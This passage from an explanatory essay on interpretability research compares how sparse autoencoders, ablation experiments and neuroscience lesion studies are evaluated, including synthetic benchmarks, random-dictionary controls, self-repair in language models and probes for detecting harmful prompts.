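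A dictionary can have high explained variance and low recovery. Suppose a network has two features, one pointing north and one pointing east, each with strength 1 when present. A quarter of texts contain only the north feature, a quarter contain only the east feature, and half contain both. A dictionary with entries for north and east reconstructs every text perfectly and uses 1.5 entries on average. A dictionary with entries for north-east, north-west and south-east also reconstructs every text perfectly. It needs two entries for north alone or east alone, but only one for both together, so its average is also 1.5. Both dictionaries explain 100% of the variance, but no entry in the second has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature.

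When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a similarity above 0.8 with any entry. But TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves fewer other descriptions that training could settle on.

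Features in real models probably vary greatly in frequency, so the team also made data in which the rarest features appeared in about 3 in a million vectors and the most common in about 6 in 100. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Explained variance gives rare features very little weight. Suppose ten features point at right angles to one another and each has strength 1 when present. One appears in half of all vectors, and the other nine appear in 1% each. A feature with frequency p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, so the common feature contributes 0.25 and the nine rare ones together contribute 0.089. A dictionary that contains only the common feature explains 74% of the variance but misses the other nine features. Such a score could easily mislead someone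 searching a model for rare but dangerous features.

The artificial data may be more crowded, and therefore harder, than data from a real model. Random directions in 100 dimensions overlap slightly, and with 20 features active at strength 1, the overlaps typically add up to a false reading of about 0.45 (√(20/100)) for a feature that is absent. The figure would be about 0.26 if 160 features were active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model that the team studied next. Still, TopK solved the equal-frequency version, so the crowding did not make that version unsolvable.

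The results also show a limit of the more hopeful theory of Peng and colleagues, which predicts that dictionaries recover the most common features first. They prove this for dictionaries whose error is within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible error. In this test, the true features could reconstruct the data with no error, but the trained dictionaries missed 29% of the variance. Even if a model has a fixed list of features, training may not get close enough to the best dictionary for the theorem to apply.

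### Artificial data with families of features

Features occurred independently in this test, which is unlikely to be true of real features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. Most features are arranged in trees, so a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. Other features tend to occur together. The dictionaries had only 4,096 entries, because dictionaries for language models presumably also have fewer entries than there are true features.

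No design recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked whether each entry was active when its closest true feature was present, using F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88 out of 1. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of each feature averaged 0.97, so the activity contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than Matryoshka did.

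Matching Pursuit gave the best reconstructions but had poor features. It chooses entries one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits whatever remains unexplained. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, it explained more of the variance but its entries matched the true features less well. It had learned to use accidental overlaps. Matryoshka had the best features despite a poor reconstruction, so anyone choosing between the two by explained variance would have picked the one with worse features.

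Korznikov and colleagues tested their own set of four designs on the same artificial data and got a different ranking. TopK did best, with an average similarity of 0.64 to the true features, and Matryoshka did worst, with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and the teams used different training settings and somewhat different measures, so it is unclear which design is best. Both teams found, however, that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features.

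Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound because a design that fails on data made entirely of linear features is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the artificial data is easier than real activity, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap. Success on the benchmark would also be weak evidence that a design works on real networks, which may represent some things in ways the benchmark leaves out.

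### Random dictionaries as a control

Even without a list of true features, researchers can test whether a trained dictionary does better than one that could not have learned them. Korznikov and colleagues made three restricted versions of each dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The first had fixed random directions, though training could still adjust when each entry was active. In the second, training could adjust the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had random activation patterns, so training could change only the directions and the thresholds.

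The team compared these with fully trained dictionaries on three common tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, one language model wrote a label for an entry and another used the label to predict which of 100 texts would activate that entry. For probing, a simple classifier had to detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single entry. For editing, the researchers replaced parts of the activity for "Paris" with parts of the activity for "Tokyo". A good edit would make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

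The best handicapped versions came close to the trained dictionaries, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single version achieved all three scores, as the results for BatchTopK show:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
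| Directions kept near a random start | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random activation patterns | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline comparison overstates how well the random versions do, because each test depends more on some parts of the dictionary than on others. Probing uses only the activation patterns, so randomizing the directions left intact the part being tested. The version with random patterns scored 0.64 on probing. Editing uses the directions too, and fully random directions reduced the score from 0.72 to 0.55. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across several models and layers, with three training runs per dictionary. The trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It is therefore fairer to call the baselines "close" to trained dictionaries than to say they "match" them, as the paper does.

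The version that did best at editing was not very random either. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any given feature. An entry made of 0.8 of the starting direction plus 0.6 of the feature therefore meets the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Training could have put a good deal of information into these directions. When the team raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31, the editing score fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.68, so this objection explains only part of the result.

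The random versions do show that raw scores are misleading. Guessing scores 0.50 on the probing test, so random activation patterns achieved more than 60% of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. The test picks whichever of a dictionary's 73,728 entries is most closely related to each concept, and with so many to choose from, some will be related by chance.

The editing score is an even weaker test because it averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. In one test on Llama 3 8B, a dictionary with random directions explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, but it scored 0.49 for editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained dictionary.

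In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary dictionaries, as a control, on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The entries were about as interpretable as those from trained models, and other quality scores were broadly similar. Some of these entries may respond to patterns in the text, since even an untrained network passes on information about which words it received. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that an entry reflects something the model has learned.

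These results don't prove that the features in trained dictionaries are false. If the random versions can pass a test, passing it isn't good evidence that a trained dictionary has found real features, but it may still have found many. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the random versions alongside it and report the difference in scores on each test.

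### Which scores can researchers trust?

Researchers can also use artificial data to test the scores used to evaluate dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 dictionaries on the 16,384-feature data and added a perfect one made directly from the true features. A trustworthy score should rank the perfect dictionary first and the others roughly by how well they match the true features.

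Probing ranked the dictionaries fairly well. Those that matched the true features better usually scored higher, with rank correlations of up to 0.76 when the task was to detect a single feature that a dictionary could be expected to contain. But the test was too easy to separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones. When the classifier could use 16 entries, almost every trained dictionary was more than 99% accurate, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This helps explain how a probing score can be informative without being enough to show that a dictionary is good.

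Another common score did much worse. It measures how well removing a few entries stops a classifier from relying on a false association, such as between being a doctor and being male. At the standard setting, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 50 or more entries, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores. Chanin could not check the interpretability and editing tests in this way, because artificial features have no meaning that can be put into words and there is no language model to edit.

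Researchers who compare dictionaries by removing entries also have to measure the effects at the same tokens. They usually measure at the token where an entry is most active, but that token depends on the dictionary. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B from the same random start, two of them with directions held near that start. Between any two dictionaries, only about 14% of entries were most active at the same token. For the entries Noël could compare directly, disagreement between dictionaries accounted for 7.6% of the variation in measured effects. That share fell to roughly zero when Noël used the same tokens for all six.

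A test on image models does separate trained dictionaries from random ones. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) paired each entry in one dictionary with the entry from another training run that pointed in the most similar direction. Li then compared how removing each entry in a pair changed the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pairs passed when the second dictionary had random directions, or when Li shuffled the pairs.

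This is an easy standard to meet, since a dictionary of random directions is very unlikely to contain a copy of a particular learned direction. Still, Li's result is evidence that many entries capture something reproducible about the model's computation, which the interpretability score could not show.

### Variables that researchers agree on

Researchers don't know in advance which variables a real language model computes, but for simple tasks they can agree on one that it ought to compute. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used such variables in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, to compare dictionary features with neurons (here, the individual numbers in an activation vector).

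One variable was the carry in addition. Adding 17 and 25 by the school method involves carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If certain units in a model hold the carry, copying their values from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should make the model leave out the carried one and answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

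For both neurons and dictionary features, a program used training examples to choose which units to swap. Mueller and colleagues also tried swapping the whole vector, and swapping directions that they had trained specifically to hold the variable. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged across layers:

| Variable | Specially trained directions | Neurons | Dictionary features | Whole vector |
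|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, simple questions | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Continent a city is in | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| Carry in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

Dictionary features did worse than neurons on all four. This seriously weakens the case for dictionaries, which depends on the claims that superposition makes neurons the wrong units and that sparse autoencoders find better ones. The specially trained directions did beat neurons, which suggests that looking for directions is sensible but that the dictionaries lacked the best ones for these variables.

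The comparison doesn't show that individual neurons have clear meanings, since the program could select many neurons at once. It also used public dictionaries from 2024, so newer ones might do better. Even a variable that researchers agree on is only a hypothesis about what the model computes. For example, all the methods did poorly on the carry, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable at all. That wouldn't be very surprising, since the small network that learned to add on a clock face did so by combining waves.

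To remove this doubt, researchers can train a network to use a circuit they have designed. Mueller and colleagues did this for the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They used the network to test circuit-finding methods, which rank the connections between a model's parts by importance. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so a random ranking scores about 0.5.

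The best method scored 0.81. One of the most direct methods, which replaces the signal on each connection in turn and measures the effect on the output, scored only 0.28, worse than guessing. On GPT-2, where nobody knows the true circuit, the same method narrowly scored best at finding a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour on this task. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may have hurt its score. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time, and changing several together can have a different effect.

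## Experiments that remove or change units

Researchers test whether a unit matters to a behaviour by changing the unit and measuring the effect. In a neural network, ablation removes a unit's signal, usually by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. Patching replaces the activation with the one the unit had on a different input. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen amount. In animals, researchers can destroy a brain area, silence it temporarily with drugs or light, or stimulate it. Patching has no close counterpart in animals, because nobody can record a brain area's exact activity in one situation and reproduce it in another.

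These experiments need a score for the behaviour, such as how strongly a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. The effect of a unit is then

effect = score with nothing changed − score with only that unit changed

The result of changing a unit depends on what value replaces it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts different replacements on a single scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 when a model reads a true statement and 1 when it reads a false version of the same statement. The midpoint is 3, and the "dose" of any new value v is (v − 3)/2. Leaving the neuron alone on the true statement is a dose of 1. Setting it to 3 is a dose of 0, which removes any sign of which version the model read. Patching in the value from the false version is a dose of −1.

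Setting the neuron to zero lowers its activation by 1.5, which is a stronger signal of falsehood than the false statement produces. A researcher might think they had deleted the neuron when they had steered the model towards "false".

### Units that can replace each other

Suppose either of two units, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour. The score is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

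| Units removed | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

If either of two units, A and B, can produce a behaviour alone, removing just one has no effect. A catalogue of each unit's individual effect would therefore list both as 0, the same as units that do nothing. Yet once A is gone, removing B eliminates the behaviour, which is an effect of 1. The opposite error occurs when a behaviour needs both units. Removing either one then has an effect of 1, so adding the two effects gives 2, twice the effect of removing both.

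The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two brain areas that move the eyes, behave much like A and B. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesions and temporary silencing, explains that both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that drive eye movements. Stimulating either area makes the eyes jump. Permanently losing one causes an animal only passing difficulty, but losing both causes lasting difficulty.

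Something similar happens when GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John. The model does this partly with attention heads, parallel parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers had already worked out the main steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others make later heads attend less to "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

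In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-mover heads from a model that preferred "Mary" over "John" by 2.57 logits (a logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token). The preference fell by only 0.28 logits, or 11%, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times the damage expected from the heads' separate effects.

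Testing every combination of units would find the ones that back each other up, but there are too many combinations. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A dictionary with 34 million entries has about 578 trillion pairs.

Gong and colleagues avoided this search by starting from the three known name movers. They measured the effect of removing every other head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also proved that measuring heads one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a useless head.

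As a control, they removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The ranking then did slightly worse than guessing, so the backups belong to this particular circuit. Only 8 of the 141 candidates were documented backups, and the ranking's average precision was 0.56, so a researcher reading down the list would also find other heads. The method also requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

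Adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked the backups lowered a measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. About half of the shortfall remained, even though this is one of the most thoroughly studied circuits in any language model.

### Units that respond but may not matter

A unit can carry information that the system doesn't use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give examples from neuroscience and language models. Researchers can decode the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models can encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they learned, and how accurately researchers can decode a property is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on it.

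A neuron in an image classifier may be highly selective, responding almost exclusively to cats, for example. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tested whether networks rely more on selective units by removing units from trained networks. In networks that recognised handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage done by removing it. In larger image networks, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

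A reply from the same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing some units greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes. The drop was larger than when random directions in the network's activity were removed, so it was not just a consequence of removing something. Overall accuracy fell only slightly more than it did for random directions.

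These findings are compatible. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit makes it fail on half the images in a single class. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points, so the unit looks unimportant unless researchers measure accuracy on that class, where it looks vital. Similarly, a transistor can seem specialised for one game because of which games the researchers tried.

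Redundancy also makes these experiments harder to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes work in which selectivity seemed not to help when units were removed one at a time, but seemed beneficial when many were removed together. Another study found that, in language tasks, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) raises the more basic objection that the rest of a trained network has developed with the unit in place. Removing the unit shows what this network loses, but not whether a network needs selective units to do the task. To study that question, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added a term to the training objective that discouraged selectivity, so the network could adapt as it learned. Their experiment tests a property of the whole network, and testing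 individual units in a trained network cannot replace it.

### Silencing a song area and destroying it

A brain can adjust after an injury, which further complicates brain experiments. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared temporary silencing with permanent damage in zebra finches and rats.

An adult male zebra finch sings a learned song with a fixed pattern. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which researchers believe generates the song's timing. Otchy and colleagues injected a drug that silenced Nif in five birds. The birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded, resembling the formless babble of young birds. Injecting the same dose just above Nif had no such effect.

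Birds can sing without Nif, although the earlier result seems to show that Nif helps produce the song. When the team destroyed Nif in five other birds, the birds began singing again two days later, and their songs were much as before. They had not sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song by practising.

The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted this skill, but rats with permanent damage to the motor cortex could still perform it when tested days later. One rat went through both procedures. A small dose of the drug impaired its timing, but ten days after researchers destroyed the area, it pressed the lever as well as before.

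To explain the difference, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once, then recovered over several hours. Activity during singing was also abnormal at first, but returned to its old pattern over the next few days as the song recovered. The direct evidence comes from only four birds in which the procedure destroyed most of Nif, but the birds that lost more of Nif also had larger changes in HVC.

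The team then simulated HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each setting off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach the threshold for firing, and the chain often stopped early. When the simulated neurons gradually adjusted their own thresholds, the chain ran to the end again. This supports the idea that Nif provides excitation that HVC normally depends on but does not store the song.

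Nif looked like part of the song's mechanism when it was silenced, but irrelevant when it was destroyed. Recording from the area downstream showed how both results could come from the same circuit, which neither experiment could have established alone. Reardon (2015) reports in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* that Karl Deisseroth, who helped develop the use of light to control neurons, was not surprised by the discrepancy. He thinks the brain works on several timescales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

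### Do language models repair themselves?

Language models can also compensate for damage, and do so immediately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer often made up for part of the loss. This surprised them because the models had not been trained with parts randomly switched off, a method that might have taught the models to cope with damage.

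Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads. They compared how much a head's output directly added to the logit of the correct next token with how much the logit fell when the head was removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed such self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was seldom complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

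Some heads showed self-repair even though no later head or neuron could have compensated for them. Rushing and Nanda traced this to a routine step called normalisation. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides its final activation vector by a number, S, that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the vector counts for more:

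change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Normalisation has offset more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it may account for about 30% of self-repair, so a small effect isn't enough to show that the model contains a backup.

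Ahmad and colleagues argue that many apparent backups don't switch on. Suppose a head raises the score of the right answer by 2, and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of what the head adds, in this case 0.5. Removing the head loses the 2 but also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1.5. The neuron seems to have compensated, but it followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

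A researcher can distinguish a counterweight from a backup by removing only half of the head's signal. The counterweight would restore half as much as it does after full ablation, or 0.25, while a backup that switches on only after a serious failure would restore nothing. Full ablation can't distinguish the two because it tests only one level of removal.

Ahmad and colleagues tried intermediate doses in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the core's signal by different amounts and measured how the contribution of each later unit, r, changed. In most cases it followed a straight line:

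contribution of r = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ passes the core's signal on. Of the 81 units tested, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at held-out doses with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

This is good evidence against sudden switching in these models, at least on this task. The high proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the team selected units whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three could be more like true backups.

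*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) breaks down the repair in another model, GPT-2 XL, by source. With ten heads removed, the model recovered 0.97 logits. The heads known for suppressing the model's current prediction are obvious counterweights, but 0.51 of the 0.97 logits came from other components. These include every other head and neuron, so some of them may be counterweights that nobody has identified.

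Whichever account is right, a language model's compensation differs from a songbird's recovery. Activity in the bird's HVC took hours or days to return to normal, and the best explanation is that its neurons changed. A language model's weights stay the same when a researcher removes a head, so any compensation comes from responses that the weights already determine. A researcher could in principle list those responses in advance, but would have to include how units affect one another.

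Ahmad and colleagues' careful study of true and false statements also left much unexplained. They tested the steps from the core neurons to the later units and from those units to the verdict, but between 43% and 47% of the total effect did not depend on the core. Their account starts at the core neurons, so it doesn't explain how earlier layers turn the words of a statement into a signal that it is true.

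### Separating three explanations of a mouse's plan

An experiment can show that a unit affects a behaviour without showing how, because several mechanisms may produce the same effect. Hu and colleagues illustrate how to choose between them with a 2016 experiment on mice. A mouse felt an object with its whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right depending on where the object had been. During the wait, neurons in part of the motor cortex on both sides of the brain carried the mouse's plan.

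The plan might depend on each side separately, on two copies that could restore each other, or on continuous cooperation between the sides. These possibilities make different predictions about what happens after researchers briefly silence the area:

| Explanation | One side silenced | Both sides silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Each side works alone | That side loses the plan | Both lose the plan |
| Each side can restore the other | That side recovers the plan | Both lose the plan |
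| Each side needs the other | Both lose the plan | Both lose the plan |

When the researchers silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement, which favours the explanation that there are two copies of the plan that can restore each other. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the end of the wait. This result would be expected under all three explanations, but it makes it unlikely that another brain area was storing the plan and could send it back. The researchers also cut the fibres that join the two halves of the brain and found that each side could then maintain the plan alone.

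A table listing the effect of each change on its own would have missed most of this. It would have shown that silencing either side alone does little lasting harm, which is also true of areas not involved in the plan. The researchers learned how the two sides were organised by choosing combinations of changes whose results would differ depending on which explanation was right, and by recording neural activity as well as behaviour.

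Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, found that in some mice, each side of the brain kept the plan while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left side erased the plan on the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. These mice had felt the object with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left side. When the researchers trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the right side tended to drive the left.

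A standard atlas of the mouse brain would list the same cell types for all these animals. It could not show which side of the brain controlled the behavior, because that depended partly on how each mouse had learned the task.

### Tools for describing mechanisms

Several tools describe how units work together, and most need some list of parts to start from. Circuit analysis treats a network as a graph and looks for the part that performs a task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as a subgraph, meaning some of the network's units and some of the connections between them. A feature dictionary leaves out these connections. As with refusal, changing a behaviour by removing a circuit doesn't prove that the circuit is the only explanation.

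Causal abstraction starts from a proposed algorithm instead. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it starts by adding the first two and stores their sum along a certain direction. The researcher runs the model on 2 + 3 + 4 and replaces the value along that direction with the value from a run on 5 + 1 + 7. If the proposal is right, the model should now add 6 and 4 and answer 10. The test of the carry in the previous section worked the same way. By predicting a particular wrong answer, the researcher tests what the direction does as well as whether it matters.

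Even a perfect score would leave more than one explanation possible. The direction might hold "the sum of the first two numbers" or "the total so far", which are the same in every sum of three numbers if the model reads from left to right. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. Longer sums might distinguish these two.

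Population geometry describes patterns across many neurons. For each side of the mouse's brain, Chen and colleagues calculated the weighted sum of activity that best predicted which way the mouse would lick. This sum is a direction in activity space, like a feature in a language model. Neurons that preferred left and right were mixed in roughly equal numbers on both sides, so the weighted sum described the planned lick more clearly than any one neuron's preference did. Hu and colleagues cite work on another part of the cortex in which researchers could still decode what an animal was doing after excluding every neuron selective for that behavior.

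Dynamical models describe how such patterns change over time. A simple one has the form

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

where x is the state of the neurons, u is the input from elsewhere, and A and B specify how each affects the next state. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* explains that researchers can learn about A by pushing the neurons into a new state and watching the circuit respond. It recommends patterns of stimulation similar to the circuit's natural activity, for much the same reason that setting a neuron in a language model to zero can mislead.

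The mouse experiment shows what a dynamical model can add. Suppose the plan has a strength of 1 on each side, and at every step each side takes the average of the two strengths. If a researcher holds the left side at 0, the right side falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. When the left side is released, the right has almost no plan left with which to restore it. In many real mice, though, the intact side kept its plan. Chen and colleagues concluded that the influence of one side on the other depends on its state, so a silenced side has little effect on the intact side but can still be restored by it. A wiring diagram would show the same fibres between the two sides whether or not their influence depended on their state.

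Some questions about networks can be answered without a list of their parts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "learning mechanics" that would use overall statistics to predict how training proceeds. The paper compares this theory to physics and the study of a network's internal parts to biology. Such a theory might predict how much better a larger model will perform, but it wouldn't explain why a model refused a particular request.

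### Are features still the right parts?

Hu and colleagues organise the steps from observation to mechanism into a preliminary principle, numbered 0, and five others. Their principles apply to any kind of unit, and here they are with questions one could ask about the Golden Gate Bridge feature:

| Principle | Question about the feature |
|---|---|
| 0. Conclusions depend on how researchers measure | Would another dictionary or kind of ablation give the same result? |
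| 1. The choice of unit is a hypothesis | Would a group of features explain the behaviour better? |
| 2. A system may not use the information it represents | Do later layers use this feature when the model writes about the bridge? |
| 3. Causal relevance differs from causal role | What operation does the feature perform? |
| 4. Individual roles differ from organisation | Which units does it depend on, and which depend on it? |
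| 5. Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the unit | Does the explanation hold for other prompts, training runs and models? |

Labelling a feature by the texts that activate it answers none of these questions. Hu and colleagues don't expect every study to answer them all or to take them in order. An answer to the last question may lead researchers back to the first. The principles help identify what a result leaves open, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough at each step.

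The fifth principle poses the greatest challenge to feature dictionaries. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models used much the same algorithm during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. They compare this to the dictionary entries that are individually unstable but together span a stable subspace. In both cases, a list of individual parts would leave out what stays the same.

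Features could still be parts of an explanation. Researchers have built circuits from dictionary features, and a common feature that recurs across training runs is a reasonable candidate for a part. But the best explanations so far have used whatever parts suited the problem: attention heads for the sentence about Mary and John, ordinary neurons for judging statements true or false, and whole populations of cells for the mouse's plan.

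The study of true and false statements illustrates what a catalogue can contribute. Before changing anything, Ahmad and colleagues scanned each model's weights for units that promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. The list included the core neurons, which the team had already noticed by another method. It also included units with equally clear labels that did nothing in the intact model or pushed against the right verdict.

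Among these units, those whose incoming weights more closely matched the core's output tended to respond more strongly to the core (a rank correlation of 0.73). The researchers could not tell from this match whether a unit would oppose the core or reinforce it. To find out, they had to change the core's signal and observe the response.

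## Whether feature catalogues help people do practical tasks

If a feature dictionary helps people understand a language model, they should be able to do some task better with it than with simpler tools. Researchers can test this without knowing the model's true features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used such a test to decide how much more work to put into sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results and announced that the team was giving research on them lower priority.

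### Detecting harmful requests

The team tried to detect whether a user's prompt asked for something harmful, even when the prompt included a jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards). They ran the prompts through Gemma 2 9B and trained classifiers on its activations.

The simpler tool was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation vector, with weights learned from labelled examples. The other classifiers used one or a few dictionary entries instead of the whole vector. Smith and colleagues thought a linear probe might rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, and that a classifier limited to a few meaningful entries would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

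They therefore tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The score was the chance that a classifier would rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 0.999. No single dictionary entry could match the probe even on the training prompts. About 20 entries together matched it on those prompts but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the dictionaries further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

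The dictionaries had lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction, instead of the original activations, scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

In an exchange about the results, Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers of this kind. Harmful intent, for example, may be a mixture of many concepts that no short list of dictionary entries matches. Smith and colleagues say they are now unsure whether to expect a perfect dictionary to do better. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether dictionary features are real, but it does give anyone who wants to detect harmful requests good reason to try a linear probe first.

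The dictionary did help the team find a fault in their data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team noticed that only the harmless examples included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. They removed such differences before training the final classifiers, so the dictionary may account for part of the linear probe's success.

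### More than a hundred other classification tasks

One task might have suited linear probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

With so many tasks and dictionaries, some dictionary would beat the standard methods on some task by luck. To guard against this, the researchers picked the method that did best on a separate set of examples for each task, and only then scored it on the test data. They did this once with five standard methods to choose from and once with dictionary classifiers added. They picked a dictionary classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

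The team then made the tasks harder by providing very few examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or giving some examples the wrong label. On average, dictionaries did not improve results under any of these conditions. They also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One entry was labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, with nothing in the label about language. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (a score of 0.99) but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

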